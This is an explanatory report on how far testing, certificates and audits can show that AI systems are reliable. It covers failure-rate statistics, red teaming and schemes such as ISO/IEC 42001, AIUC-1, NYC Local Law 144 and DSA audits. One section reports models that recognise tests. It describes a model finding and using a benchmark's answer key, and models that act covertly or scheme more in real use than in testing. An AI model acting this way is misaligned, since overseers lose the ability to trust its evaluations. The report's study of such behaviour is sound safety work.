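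Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. A standard test with a 5% chance of falsely signaling a change when run once has about a 19% chance of doing so at least once when run at ten evenly spaced points as the record grows.

Sequential methods account for repeated checks. The simplest is to set the number of checks beforehand and divide the 5% error allowance among them. With 12 monthly checks, the upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure rises from 3/n to about 5.5/n.

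The sequential probability ratio test lets the team check the results after every conversation. The team chooses an acceptable failure rate, say 0.05%, and an unacceptable one, say 0.1%. It then tracks how likely the record is under the acceptable rate, divided by how likely it is under the unacceptable rate. This ratio starts at 1, rises by about 0.05% with each clean conversation and halves with each failure. The team accepts the chatbot if the ratio reaches 20 and rejects it if the ratio falls to 1/20.

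If the true failure rate is 0.1% or more, the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the team checks it. Without any failures, acceptance takes about 6,000 conversations, twice as many as the fixed test needs, and each failure adds about 1,400. The method assumes a constant failure rate, so the team still needs control charts to detect drift.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

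Some systems need failure rates far below those in the table. Civil airliners, for example, must have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines what evidence could support such a figure.

They calculated that if an assessor with no prior opinion about a program watches it run for t hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t ÷ (t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half. To expect an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, the assessor would need to have already seen a billion such hours, or about 114,000 years.

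Fixing faults as they appear improves a program less and less, because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first and later repairs remove rarer ones. In Littlewood and Strigini's data on a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions must run for ten billion hours, on average, before it fails. Engineers who tested 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

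In a redundant system, separate teams write several versions of a program and the system follows the majority. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, at least two will fail in the same run about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 90 million hours. If the failures are not independent, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours.

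The difference matters because programmers make similar mistakes and some inputs are hard for every version, as faint bleeds are for both software and radiologists. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. Butler and Finelli argue that showing that joint failures are rare enough would again require an infeasible amount of testing.

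### What other evidence can add

Some of the confidence in a system can come from evidence gathered before testing. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) calculated how much prior evidence could reduce the testing needed to show, with 95% confidence, that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers.

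| Evidence before road testing | Miles without a death needed |
|---|---|
| None used (standard calculation) | 275 million |
| 90% confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers | 69 million |
| 10% confidence that they are | 476 million |

The 90% could come from checks on a simple, separate safety system that stops the car when the main software fails. When prior confidence is weak, the method requires more miles than the standard calculation because it makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with the evidence.

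The saving depends on how well the 90% is justified. A developer's record of building safe products gives only limited confidence in the next one. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n attempts, an assessor who started with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes give 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product falls short. Mathematical proofs can also add confidence, but they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong.

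A system's operating history can support larger claims as it grows. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of a new aircraft type that has made perhaps 1,000 test flights and may eventually make hundreds of millions. At first, the certifier needs confidence only in the small fleet that will fly for the next six months. If that fleet has no failures, its record supports confidence in a larger fleet for the following six months. A company could expand access to a chatbot in the same way, provided it does not change the chatbot between stages.

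A clean safety record is weaker evidence when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. In the paper's example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, and 1,000 clean winter scenarios provide as much evidence as about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software changes to future work, so a developer cannot apply that figure to a model update.

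Monitoring records also need to distinguish between types of failure. A car's safety monitor, for example, can brake for no reason or fail to brake for a hazard. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that logs which count failures without giving their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

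Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, showed that a long record without failures can even reduce an assessor's confidence in a system, if the assessor starts with too little confidence in it and doubts that its runs are independent. Such a record is also consistent with a system that fails in rare bursts and has not yet had its first.

In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that they had never meant to set one numerical limit for all software. The level of dependability that engineers can demonstrate varies with the system and the evidence they can collect. By 2011, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. But as the number of runs grows, the main doubt becomes whether the simulation is realistic and the scoring program is correct.

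### Problems that more tests do not solve

A test may measure the wrong thing. Kaur notes that people cite very different test suites as evidence that a model is safe to release. One of them, XSTest, includes 250 harmless prompts to check whether a model refuses them. Another, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions, and a model could answer these correctly but still give dangerous advice in conversation. A model may also refuse a harmful request in its usual wording but comply when the user puts it in the past tense or in another language.

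Real use may also differ from the test. A support chatbot might never fail in three million English test conversations. But if 5% of its customers write in Polish and it fails in 10% of those conversations, its overall failure rate is 0.5%, 5,000 times the bound from the test.

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real queries. These benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, although they may still resemble real attacks. A developer can make its tests more like ordinary use by sampling or replaying real conversations.

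Attackers search for the inputs that make a system fail. If one prompt in a million defeats a safeguard, ordinary users will rarely enter one that does. But an attacker whose program tries a million random prompts has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and can then reuse and publish it. The average failure rate in ordinary conversations doesn't predict how often the safeguard will fail after that.

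Developers hire red teams to attack their systems before others do. Kaur counts 100 attempts by one expert as a single trial if each attempt builds on the last. How much a failed attack proves depends on how well the red team can tell weak models from strong ones. Suppose the team can break 90% of weak models but only 10% of strong ones. Its attack is then nine times as likely to fail against a strong model as against a weak one. If the team can instead break 85% of strong models, its attack is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against a strong one.

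A developer can estimate how often the team succeeds against weak models by asking the team to attack a model with a known weakness. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report the success rate.

### Models that recognise a test

Many models can distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of both and asked which were which. In a random pair of one test and one real conversation, models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than those companies' older ones.

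A test can give misleading results if the model recognizes that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Claude Opus 4.6 identified a web-research benchmark from the style of its questions, found the answer key and used it. The paper also cites Anthropic's finding that a model's internal activity showed signs that it thought it was being tested for about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, but for fewer than 1% of real conversations.

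Evidence is mixed on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. In work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, models took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes effects that varied in size and direction between models. One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

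Running more tests does not reveal how much a model's behavior differs between testing and real use. In a hypothetical example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, below the permitted 10%. If it schemes 20 percentage points more often in real use, the true rate is 25%. A million further test runs would only measure the 5% more precisely.

A failure in a test shows that the model can fail in that way. A low failure rate in tests needs supporting evidence from real use, for example from having the same grader score test and live conversations. This comparison works for fairly common failures that leave signs in the transcript, but it is much less useful for sabotage that a model might attempt once in a million conversations and try to hide.

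### A complete statement for a support chatbot

An online shop could make the following statement about its support chatbot. All the figures are invented.

*From 1 July to 30 September 2026, version 3.1 of the chatbot handled 400,000 conversations in English about orders and refunds. Trained reviewers read a random sample of 6,000 and found four in which the chatbot promised a refund that the shop's policy did not allow. After allowance for chance and for failures the reviewers missed, the shop has 95% confidence that this happened in at most 0.20% of the conversations, or about 800. On 1 June it had set a maximum of 0.25%. The claim does not cover other errors, other languages or deliberate attempts to trick the chatbot. The shop will rely on it until 31 December 2026, or until the model, its instructions, the refund policy or the mix of customers changes materially.*

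The reviewers found four failures in 6,000 conversations, a rate of 0.07%. Even if they missed none, the true rate could be as high as 0.17% because of chance. The shop planted 60 known failures among the conversations to measure how many the reviewers miss, and they caught 57. Because this trial was small, they may catch as few as 86% of real failures. Dividing 0.17% by 0.86 gives an upper bound of 0.20% on the true failure rate. The shop calculated each of the two limits with 97.5% confidence, so both hold together with at least 95% confidence.

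The shop drew its sample at random from the full log, so similar conversations do not invalidate the bound for that quarter, although they would in a test built from templates. The sampled conversations were with real customers, so the system's ability to recognize tests probably had little effect. An outside auditor who confirmed the figures would also state how thorough the audit was, for example as an AI Assurance Level.

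Using the result from October to December requires further assumptions, and the shop's monitoring has to keep checking them.

| Assumption | What the shop checks |
|---|---|
| The chatbot has not changed | Model version, instructions, the documents it looks up, and nightly regression tests |
| Customers use it in the same way | The mix of topics, products and types of customer |
| The log is complete | Logged conversations against the web server's own count |
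| Reviewers still catch failures | New planted failures every month, including kinds that customers have complained about |
| The failure rate has not risen | A fresh random sample every month, with a sequential test |
| Nobody has found a trick that works | Bursts of similar messages and unusual refund promises |
| Regression tests still reflect real behaviour | The same grader's results on tests and on live conversations |

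Planted failures test the reviewers only on mistakes that somebody thought of. To find others, the shop could compare the refunds customers claim with those its policy allows. This comparison does not depend on anyone's reading of the conversations.

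## What existing certificates and compulsory audits have shown

Most buyers see a supplier's existing certificate or read a report published to comply with a law, and never commission their own audit. The table compares seven schemes.

| Scheme | What it examines | Against what | By whom | What a reader learns about the system in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages its AI | An international standard | A certification body | That the organisation follows certain procedures |
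| SOC 2 report | A supplier's controls, mainly over security | US accountants' criteria | An accounting firm | Whether the controls worked during a stated period |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An AI agent and the controls around it | A private standard | An audit firm and the standard's owner | How the agent withstood recent attacks |
| EU conformity assessment | A high-risk AI system before sale | The EU AI Act | The provider or an outside body | That the assessor found it lawful, and its stated accuracy |
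| New York bias audit | A hiring tool's results by sex and race | A set calculation with no pass mark | An auditor the employer hires | How results differed between groups in the data used |
| EU platform audit | A large platform's compliance | The Digital Services Act | An auditor the platform hires | An opinion on each legal duty |
| Singapore's 2025 pilot | A working generative AI application | Risks chosen for that application | A specialist tester | How the application behaved in tests built for it |

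### ISO/IEC 42001 and the rules for certifiers

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. To be certified, an organisation must assess the risks of its AI and how the AI affects people, choose controls, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. It must also decide what to measure, how and when. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so two developers of tools that check scans for bleeds could both qualify for certificates even if one tool misses three times as many bleeds as the other.

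A certifier reads documents, interviews staff and samples records to see whether the organisation follows its own procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year.

ISO/IEC 42006, a separate standard, applies to the certifiers. It adds to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems and is meant to support their competence, consistency and reliability, according to IEC (2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) describes AI certification as a new market that needs specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff. The US accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba, before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so some early certificates came from certifiers that did not have to meet such criteria.

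A hospital that receives a developer's certificate should first read its scope, which may cover only one office or product line. It could then ask for records that the certified procedures should have produced, such as the developer's latest monitoring results for the triage tool, the minimum sensitivity it had set, and what it did the last time a new version fell short. If the developer cannot find these records, the hospital has reason to doubt that the procedures work.

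### What a certified process is worth

The best argument for certifying a developer's process is that the process outlasts any single test result. A sensitivity figure for version 4.2 may be a poor guide to version 4.3, but the procedure for testing new versions applies to both. Because testing alone cannot show very low failure rates, buyers also need evidence of how carefully a developer works. A certifier can check things that no test of the tool's output would reveal, such as whether complaints from hospitals reach an engineer. One certificate also serves every customer, including small hospitals that could not afford an audit.

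All this helps patients only if good procedures lead to good results. A developer can faithfully follow a procedure that allows too many missed bleeds. Financial auditors recognize this problem and distinguish between testing a company's controls and testing the results directly. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) describes an audit of the online shop Zalando. The company often had controls in place, but the auditors never found them sufficient to support an opinion and tested results directly, sometimes alongside the controls.

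Hospitals could check how well a certificate predicts a tool's performance by running tools from certified and uncertified developers on the same scans. If the certified developers' tools did no better, hospitals could still use the certificate as evidence of orderly records, but should not pay extra for it in the hope of missing fewer bleeds.

### SOC 2 reports and the AIUC-1 standard

Business customers in the United States commonly ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, and an accounting firm examines the supplier's controls over security. The supplier can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists the auditor's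 tests and any exceptions.

A SOC 2 Type 2 report gives more detail than an ISO certificate. For example, a hospital group could learn that the supplier of its booking assistant had promptly removed former employees' access in 24 of the 25 cases the auditor sampled, but it would not learn how often the assistant cancels the wrong appointment. The report's processing integrity category comes closest to covering such errors, since it concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, but suppliers can leave it out.

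AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents owned by the private company AIUC, is meant to fill part of this gap. In 2026 AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and quarterly retesting of the agent (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Desai, who heads a company that sells AI assurance, calls it a promising step. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes the quarterly tests as red-teaming and lets certified companies display the AIUC-1 mark in its public registry.

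Quarterly testing suits agents because an agent's underlying model may well change within a year of an audit. The standard also changes every quarter, according to Sensiba. This helps testers keep up with new attacks, but spring results may not be comparable with autumn results.

The supplier has a good deal of control over an AIUC-1 certificate. The standard does not define an AI agent, so the supplier decides which of its products to submit. The supplier also chooses the audit firm. AIUC both runs the technical tests and accredits the audit firms, whereas ISO certifiers answer to a separate accreditation body. A hospital group should therefore check that the certificate covers its own booking assistant, with the same tools and permissions. It should also ask how many attacks of each kind the testers tried, because a few failed attacks are weak evidence of security, and even a large number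 does not show that the assistant would resist attacks invented after the test.

### When the EU AI Act requires an outside body

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before it goes on sale. Who carries it out depends on what the system is for.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring, education and most other uses that the Act lists as high-risk | The provider |
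| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied the relevant harmonised European standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems whose provider has not done so | A notified body |
| AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

A tool that triages medical scans would normally need a notified body, because EU rules on medical devices require one for most diagnostic software. The provider of a filter that rejects thousands of job applicants would instead check its own quality management and technical documentation, confirm that the filter's development and monitoring match the documents, sign a declaration and apply the CE mark. Buyers can tell which route was used because a notified body's identification number appears next to the mark if one took part.

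The EU AI Act limits outside assessment, at least at first, and relies on providers instead. Lawmakers reasoned that professional certifiers had long experience with product safety but little with AI systems outside that field. The drawback is that a rejected applicant has no way to check the provider's documents.

The EU AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy and how the provider measured it, but the Act asks only for an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sets no general minimum. A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for the uses the Act lists and five for regulated products. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the system continues to learn after its release and the provider described the change in advance. The main duties for hiring and credit tools do not apply until December 2027, so there is no record yet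 of how well self-assessment works.

### The calculation in New York's Local Law 144

New York City has a longer record. Its Local Law 144 covers automated tools that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates.

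The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for female applicants is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

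Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing rule of thumb, US regulators treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method may disadvantage a group. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 complies if it posts the figure, although it may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

The law does not require a confidence interval either. With only 100 men and 100 women, an observed ratio of 0.8 is consistent with true ratios from about 0.6 to 1.1. With 1,000 of each, the range narrows to about 0.73 to 0.88.

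When a tool scores applicants without selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but the employer may use a different cut-off. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

Missing data can also make the figure meaningless. Suppose the first tool also assessed 30 people who did not state their sex. If all 30 were women and none advanced, the selection rate for women would be 40 out of 130 and the impact ratio 0.62. If all 30 advanced, the ratio would be 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, under the unlikely assumption that all the missing people belong to one group. If their make-up matched that of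 the known applicants, 28% could still be below 0.8.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations. At least 83% of the audits lacked data on the sex or race of some applicants, and 86% did not give the date when the employer first used the tool, which the law requires.

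Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. The rules let employers pool these records with those of other employers that use the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Another 16% used "test data", which the rules allow when there are too few real records. Some auditors produced the test scores with a random number generator. Random scores differ between groups only by chance, so these audits provide no evidence about the tool.

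*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Although the rules prescribe how to calculate impact ratios, 54% of the audits reported a ratio above 1 for at least one group, which should not happen because each group is compared with the most selected group.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. *Null Compliance* (2024), an earlier study, found nine such ratios among 386. These figures are not directly comparable, because one low ratio is enough to put an audit among the 53%, and the 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. The 53% figure also comes from a later study that covered many more audits.

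### Why most employers posted nothing

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job applicant might. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York. Most of the employers hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to shops or warehouses. In September 2024 a crowd-sourced tracker still listed only 25 companies that had posted reports, two of which had since removed them, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

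The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same software and only one of them need an audit. Outsiders cannot see how much weight an employer gives to a score. A missing report might mean that the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law does not cover it, or is breaking the law. The researchers call this state of public knowledge "null compliance", and they reject the conclusion that 95% of employers broke the law.

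The employers' replies support this caution. Of the 26 that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply.

Other evidence suggests that some employers were hiding results. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. One employer in the *Null Compliance* research had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. Employers have a motive to hide a poor ratio, since it could help a rejected applicant who sues, while the fine for each violation is at most $1,500 a day.

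Legal discretion is therefore a good defence for an individual employer that has published no audit, but it does not show that the law is working. If most of these employers are outside the law's scope, many applicants face automated screening that nobody has to audit. If most are within it, the law is failing to produce the audits it requires. The city could find out which is true by requiring every large employer to state publicly whether it uses a covered tool and, if it thinks its software is exempt, which part of the definition the software does not meet.

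### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

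The department had relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the complaints process by calling the city's 311 helpline, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, conducts bias audits under this law.

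The 17 problems were possible violations that nobody had established in a formal proceeding. They concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. The count does not cover employers that posted no audit, because the department took its 32 companies from published lists of employers that had posted one.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints, consult the city's technology office and check whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. This refusal leaves the main weakness in place, because applicants who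 do not know that software rejected them cannot complain about it.

Enforcement may still become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the department had more money and staff and was enforcing consumer and worker protection laws in general more aggressively under a new commissioner. This may not extend to hiring tools.

### The EU's audits of large platforms

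The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year. Auditors check whether each company meets its duties on matters such as content moderation, advertising, the protection of children and the recommender systems that choose what users see. The company must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to public health and civic debate. Each company hires its own auditor and must publish the audit report.

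The overall results look severe. KPMG, which also audits some of the platforms, compared 23 audit reports from 2025 and found that 19 gave a negative overall opinion. Only Stripchat, an adult site, received a fully positive one. Snapchat's was positive with comments, and the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

The opinions on individual duties were much better than the overall opinions, with 79% positive, 15% positive with comments and 6% negative. The two sets of figures are compatible because one negative conclusion is normally enough to make the overall opinion negative. If a platform had 50 duties and a 6% chance of failing each one independently, it would have about a 95% chance of failing at least one. The separate opinions are therefore more informative than the overall one.

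KPMG reports that the share of negative opinions fell from 11% in 2024 to 6% in 2025, and calls this a steady improvement. Platforms may well have improved, but the share could also fall if auditors reached no conclusion on duties that platforms had previously failed. The percentages for the three types of opinion add up to 100, so they apparently leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion.

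*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the first round of audits to give negative conclusions on systemic risk. FTI found, for example, that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems affected systemic risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the European Commission's continuing investigation, and then hired a different firm, BDO. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

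BDO was following guidance from an audit industry group, which in many cases advises members not to give an opinion on a duty while the Commission is investigating it. The group's stated reason is that the Commission may have important evidence the auditor has not seen. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no legal basis for leaving these gaps. FTI's work also shows that an auditor can report its own evidence during an investigation. The industry's practice removes independent scrutiny from duties on which the regulator already has doubts.

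### How auditors handled vague criteria

Auditors have to decide what words in the Act such as "timely" and "frequently" mean before they can judge whether a platform complies. Holznagel found that EY, which audited Facebook, generally copied the legal text into its report as the audit criteria and added Facebook's own definitions where these existed. Facebook defined "timely" decisions on users' complaints as those made within 72 hours. Under its contract, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

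Checking Facebook against its own definitions is still useful because the reports made definitions such as the 72 hours public, so regulators and users can now object to them. FTI went further at X by using published readability tests to judge whether the terms of service were in plain language, so readers could see both the measure and the benchmark.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors applied the same rules to YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round. One rule requires platforms to let users change how the recommender system chooses content. EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the settings. For Facebook and Instagram, EY reported only that the option was available and easy to find. KPMG said it could not determine whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the year, because it lacked evidence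 on all the changes TikTok had made to the system.

The platforms also may not show advertisements based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" are under 18. For Facebook and Instagram, EY accepted the ages that users had stated. For YouTube, EY said it had validated the sorting of children and adults "with reasonable accuracy", but published neither a method nor an error rate.

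TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted the limits of the evidence, while the other platforms received positive conclusions despite similar difficulties. Differences between the four platforms' audit opinions could therefore reflect how candid their auditors were. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests. But in its report on YouTube, EY expressly gives no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and Holznagel found similar statements in reports by KPMG and Deloitte.

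Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors also run simulated users. To test the rule on children, an auditor could create accounts that have the same interests and differ only in age, then compare the advertisements they receive. Repeating this every month would show whether the protection still works after the platform changes its algorithms. The auditor could publish the number of accounts, the difference found and its margin of error.

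### Singapore's assurance pilot

In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority began a pilot to test generative AI applications. It paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications were in use or close to it, in fields including healthcare and finance. Participation was voluntary, and the aim was to learn how to test such applications, not to pass or fail them.

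Each pair first decided which risks mattered for the application and then designed tests for them, using methods that included prepared questions, deliberate attacks, human review and grading by language models. The organisers published their lessons in May 2025. Testers should choose risks to suit the context, since general model benchmarks seldom cover what can go wrong in a particular business. Suitable test data may not exist, and testers often have to create it with help from people who know the work. Testing only the final answer may not be enough, so testers may need to examine intermediate steps, such as which documents the application retrieved. Language models are useful graders, but people have to check their judgements.

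To test its assistant this way, the hospital group would work with nurses to write questions about symptoms patients actually describe, and would check the booking system as well as the assistant's reply. The group would learn more about wrong appointments from this test than from any of the certificates above. It would still have to set a maximum failure rate beforehand and agree how long the result stays valid, because the pilot set neither for its participants.

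The organisations that volunteered for the pilot were probably more confident in their applications than others, so the pilot cannot show how well generative AI works in general. In July 2025 Singapore turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. It also covers agents and risks such as data leaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI reads.

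## Who may audit frontier AI companies, and on what terms

An audit report is worth little if the audited company can influence the auditor. This risk is greatest with frontier developers, because few outsiders understand their technology and the developers hold nearly all the evidence. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found widespread doubts about the science of evaluating these models and the independence of the evaluators.

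### What can sway an auditor

An auditor paid by the company it audits knows that it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. Even an honest auditor's work can favor the company if the company chooses which reports to release. Suppose an honest auditor has a 20% chance of mistakenly passing a faulty system. If the company commissions five such audits in confidence and the auditors' mistakes are independent, it has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one pass to publish.

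Advisory work threatens an auditor's independence because the adviser may later have to audit its own advice. Milder conflicts of interest are common in a small field. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, agreed in November 2026 to assess whether OpenAI's training encourages scheming. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) discloses that the two organisations had already worked together on stress-testing OpenAI's methods of preventing scheming. Joint research is different from selling advice, and it probably helped Apollo learn what to look for, but it also gave Apollo a working relationship to protect.

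The company also controls what the auditor sees and often what the auditor may publish. An auditor who expects to lose access after a critical report has much the same reason to be cautious as one who expects to lose a fee. This applies even to nonprofit evaluators that take no money from the company.

People move between evaluators and developers, and many of them know one another. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and argues that under the rules for accountants METR would probably have to withdraw from judging Anthropic. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

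### What financial auditing has tried

Financial auditors faced all these problems earlier. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for providing it with other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and Andersen collapsed soon after.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers companies listed on US stock markets. It bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and requires independent directors to choose the auditor. The lead audit partner must be replaced after five years. If someone who worked on the audit becomes the company's chief executive or finance chief within a year, the audit firm cannot audit the company. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors, funded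 partly by a compulsory fee on listed companies.

Companies still pay their own financial auditors, and audit quality is mixed. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The PCAOB chooses many audits for inspection because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct. Even so, two decades of supervision have not made audits reliable enough to accept without checking. There is no comparable figure for frontier AI because no inspector routinely reviews the evaluators' work.

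Accountants also have long, detailed standards to judge accounts against, while auditors of frontier AI still have to choose or invent most of their criteria. Stricter rules on independence would not give AI auditors such standards.

### Proposed remedies and the objections to them

The best evidence for changing who pays auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, some factories have to commission environmental audits, and they used to choose and pay the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with these factories. For a random group of them, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than the usual ones to falsely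 report a reading as within the legal limit, and the factories in the group cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the source of payment mattered. Its auditors also measured smoke and waste water against fixed limits, which made their errors easy to catch. A pool for AI audits would need somebody to run it, set the fees and assign the work. If a government did so, it could underfund the pool or favour friendly firms. Random assignment could send auditors to a developer whose technology they did not understand.

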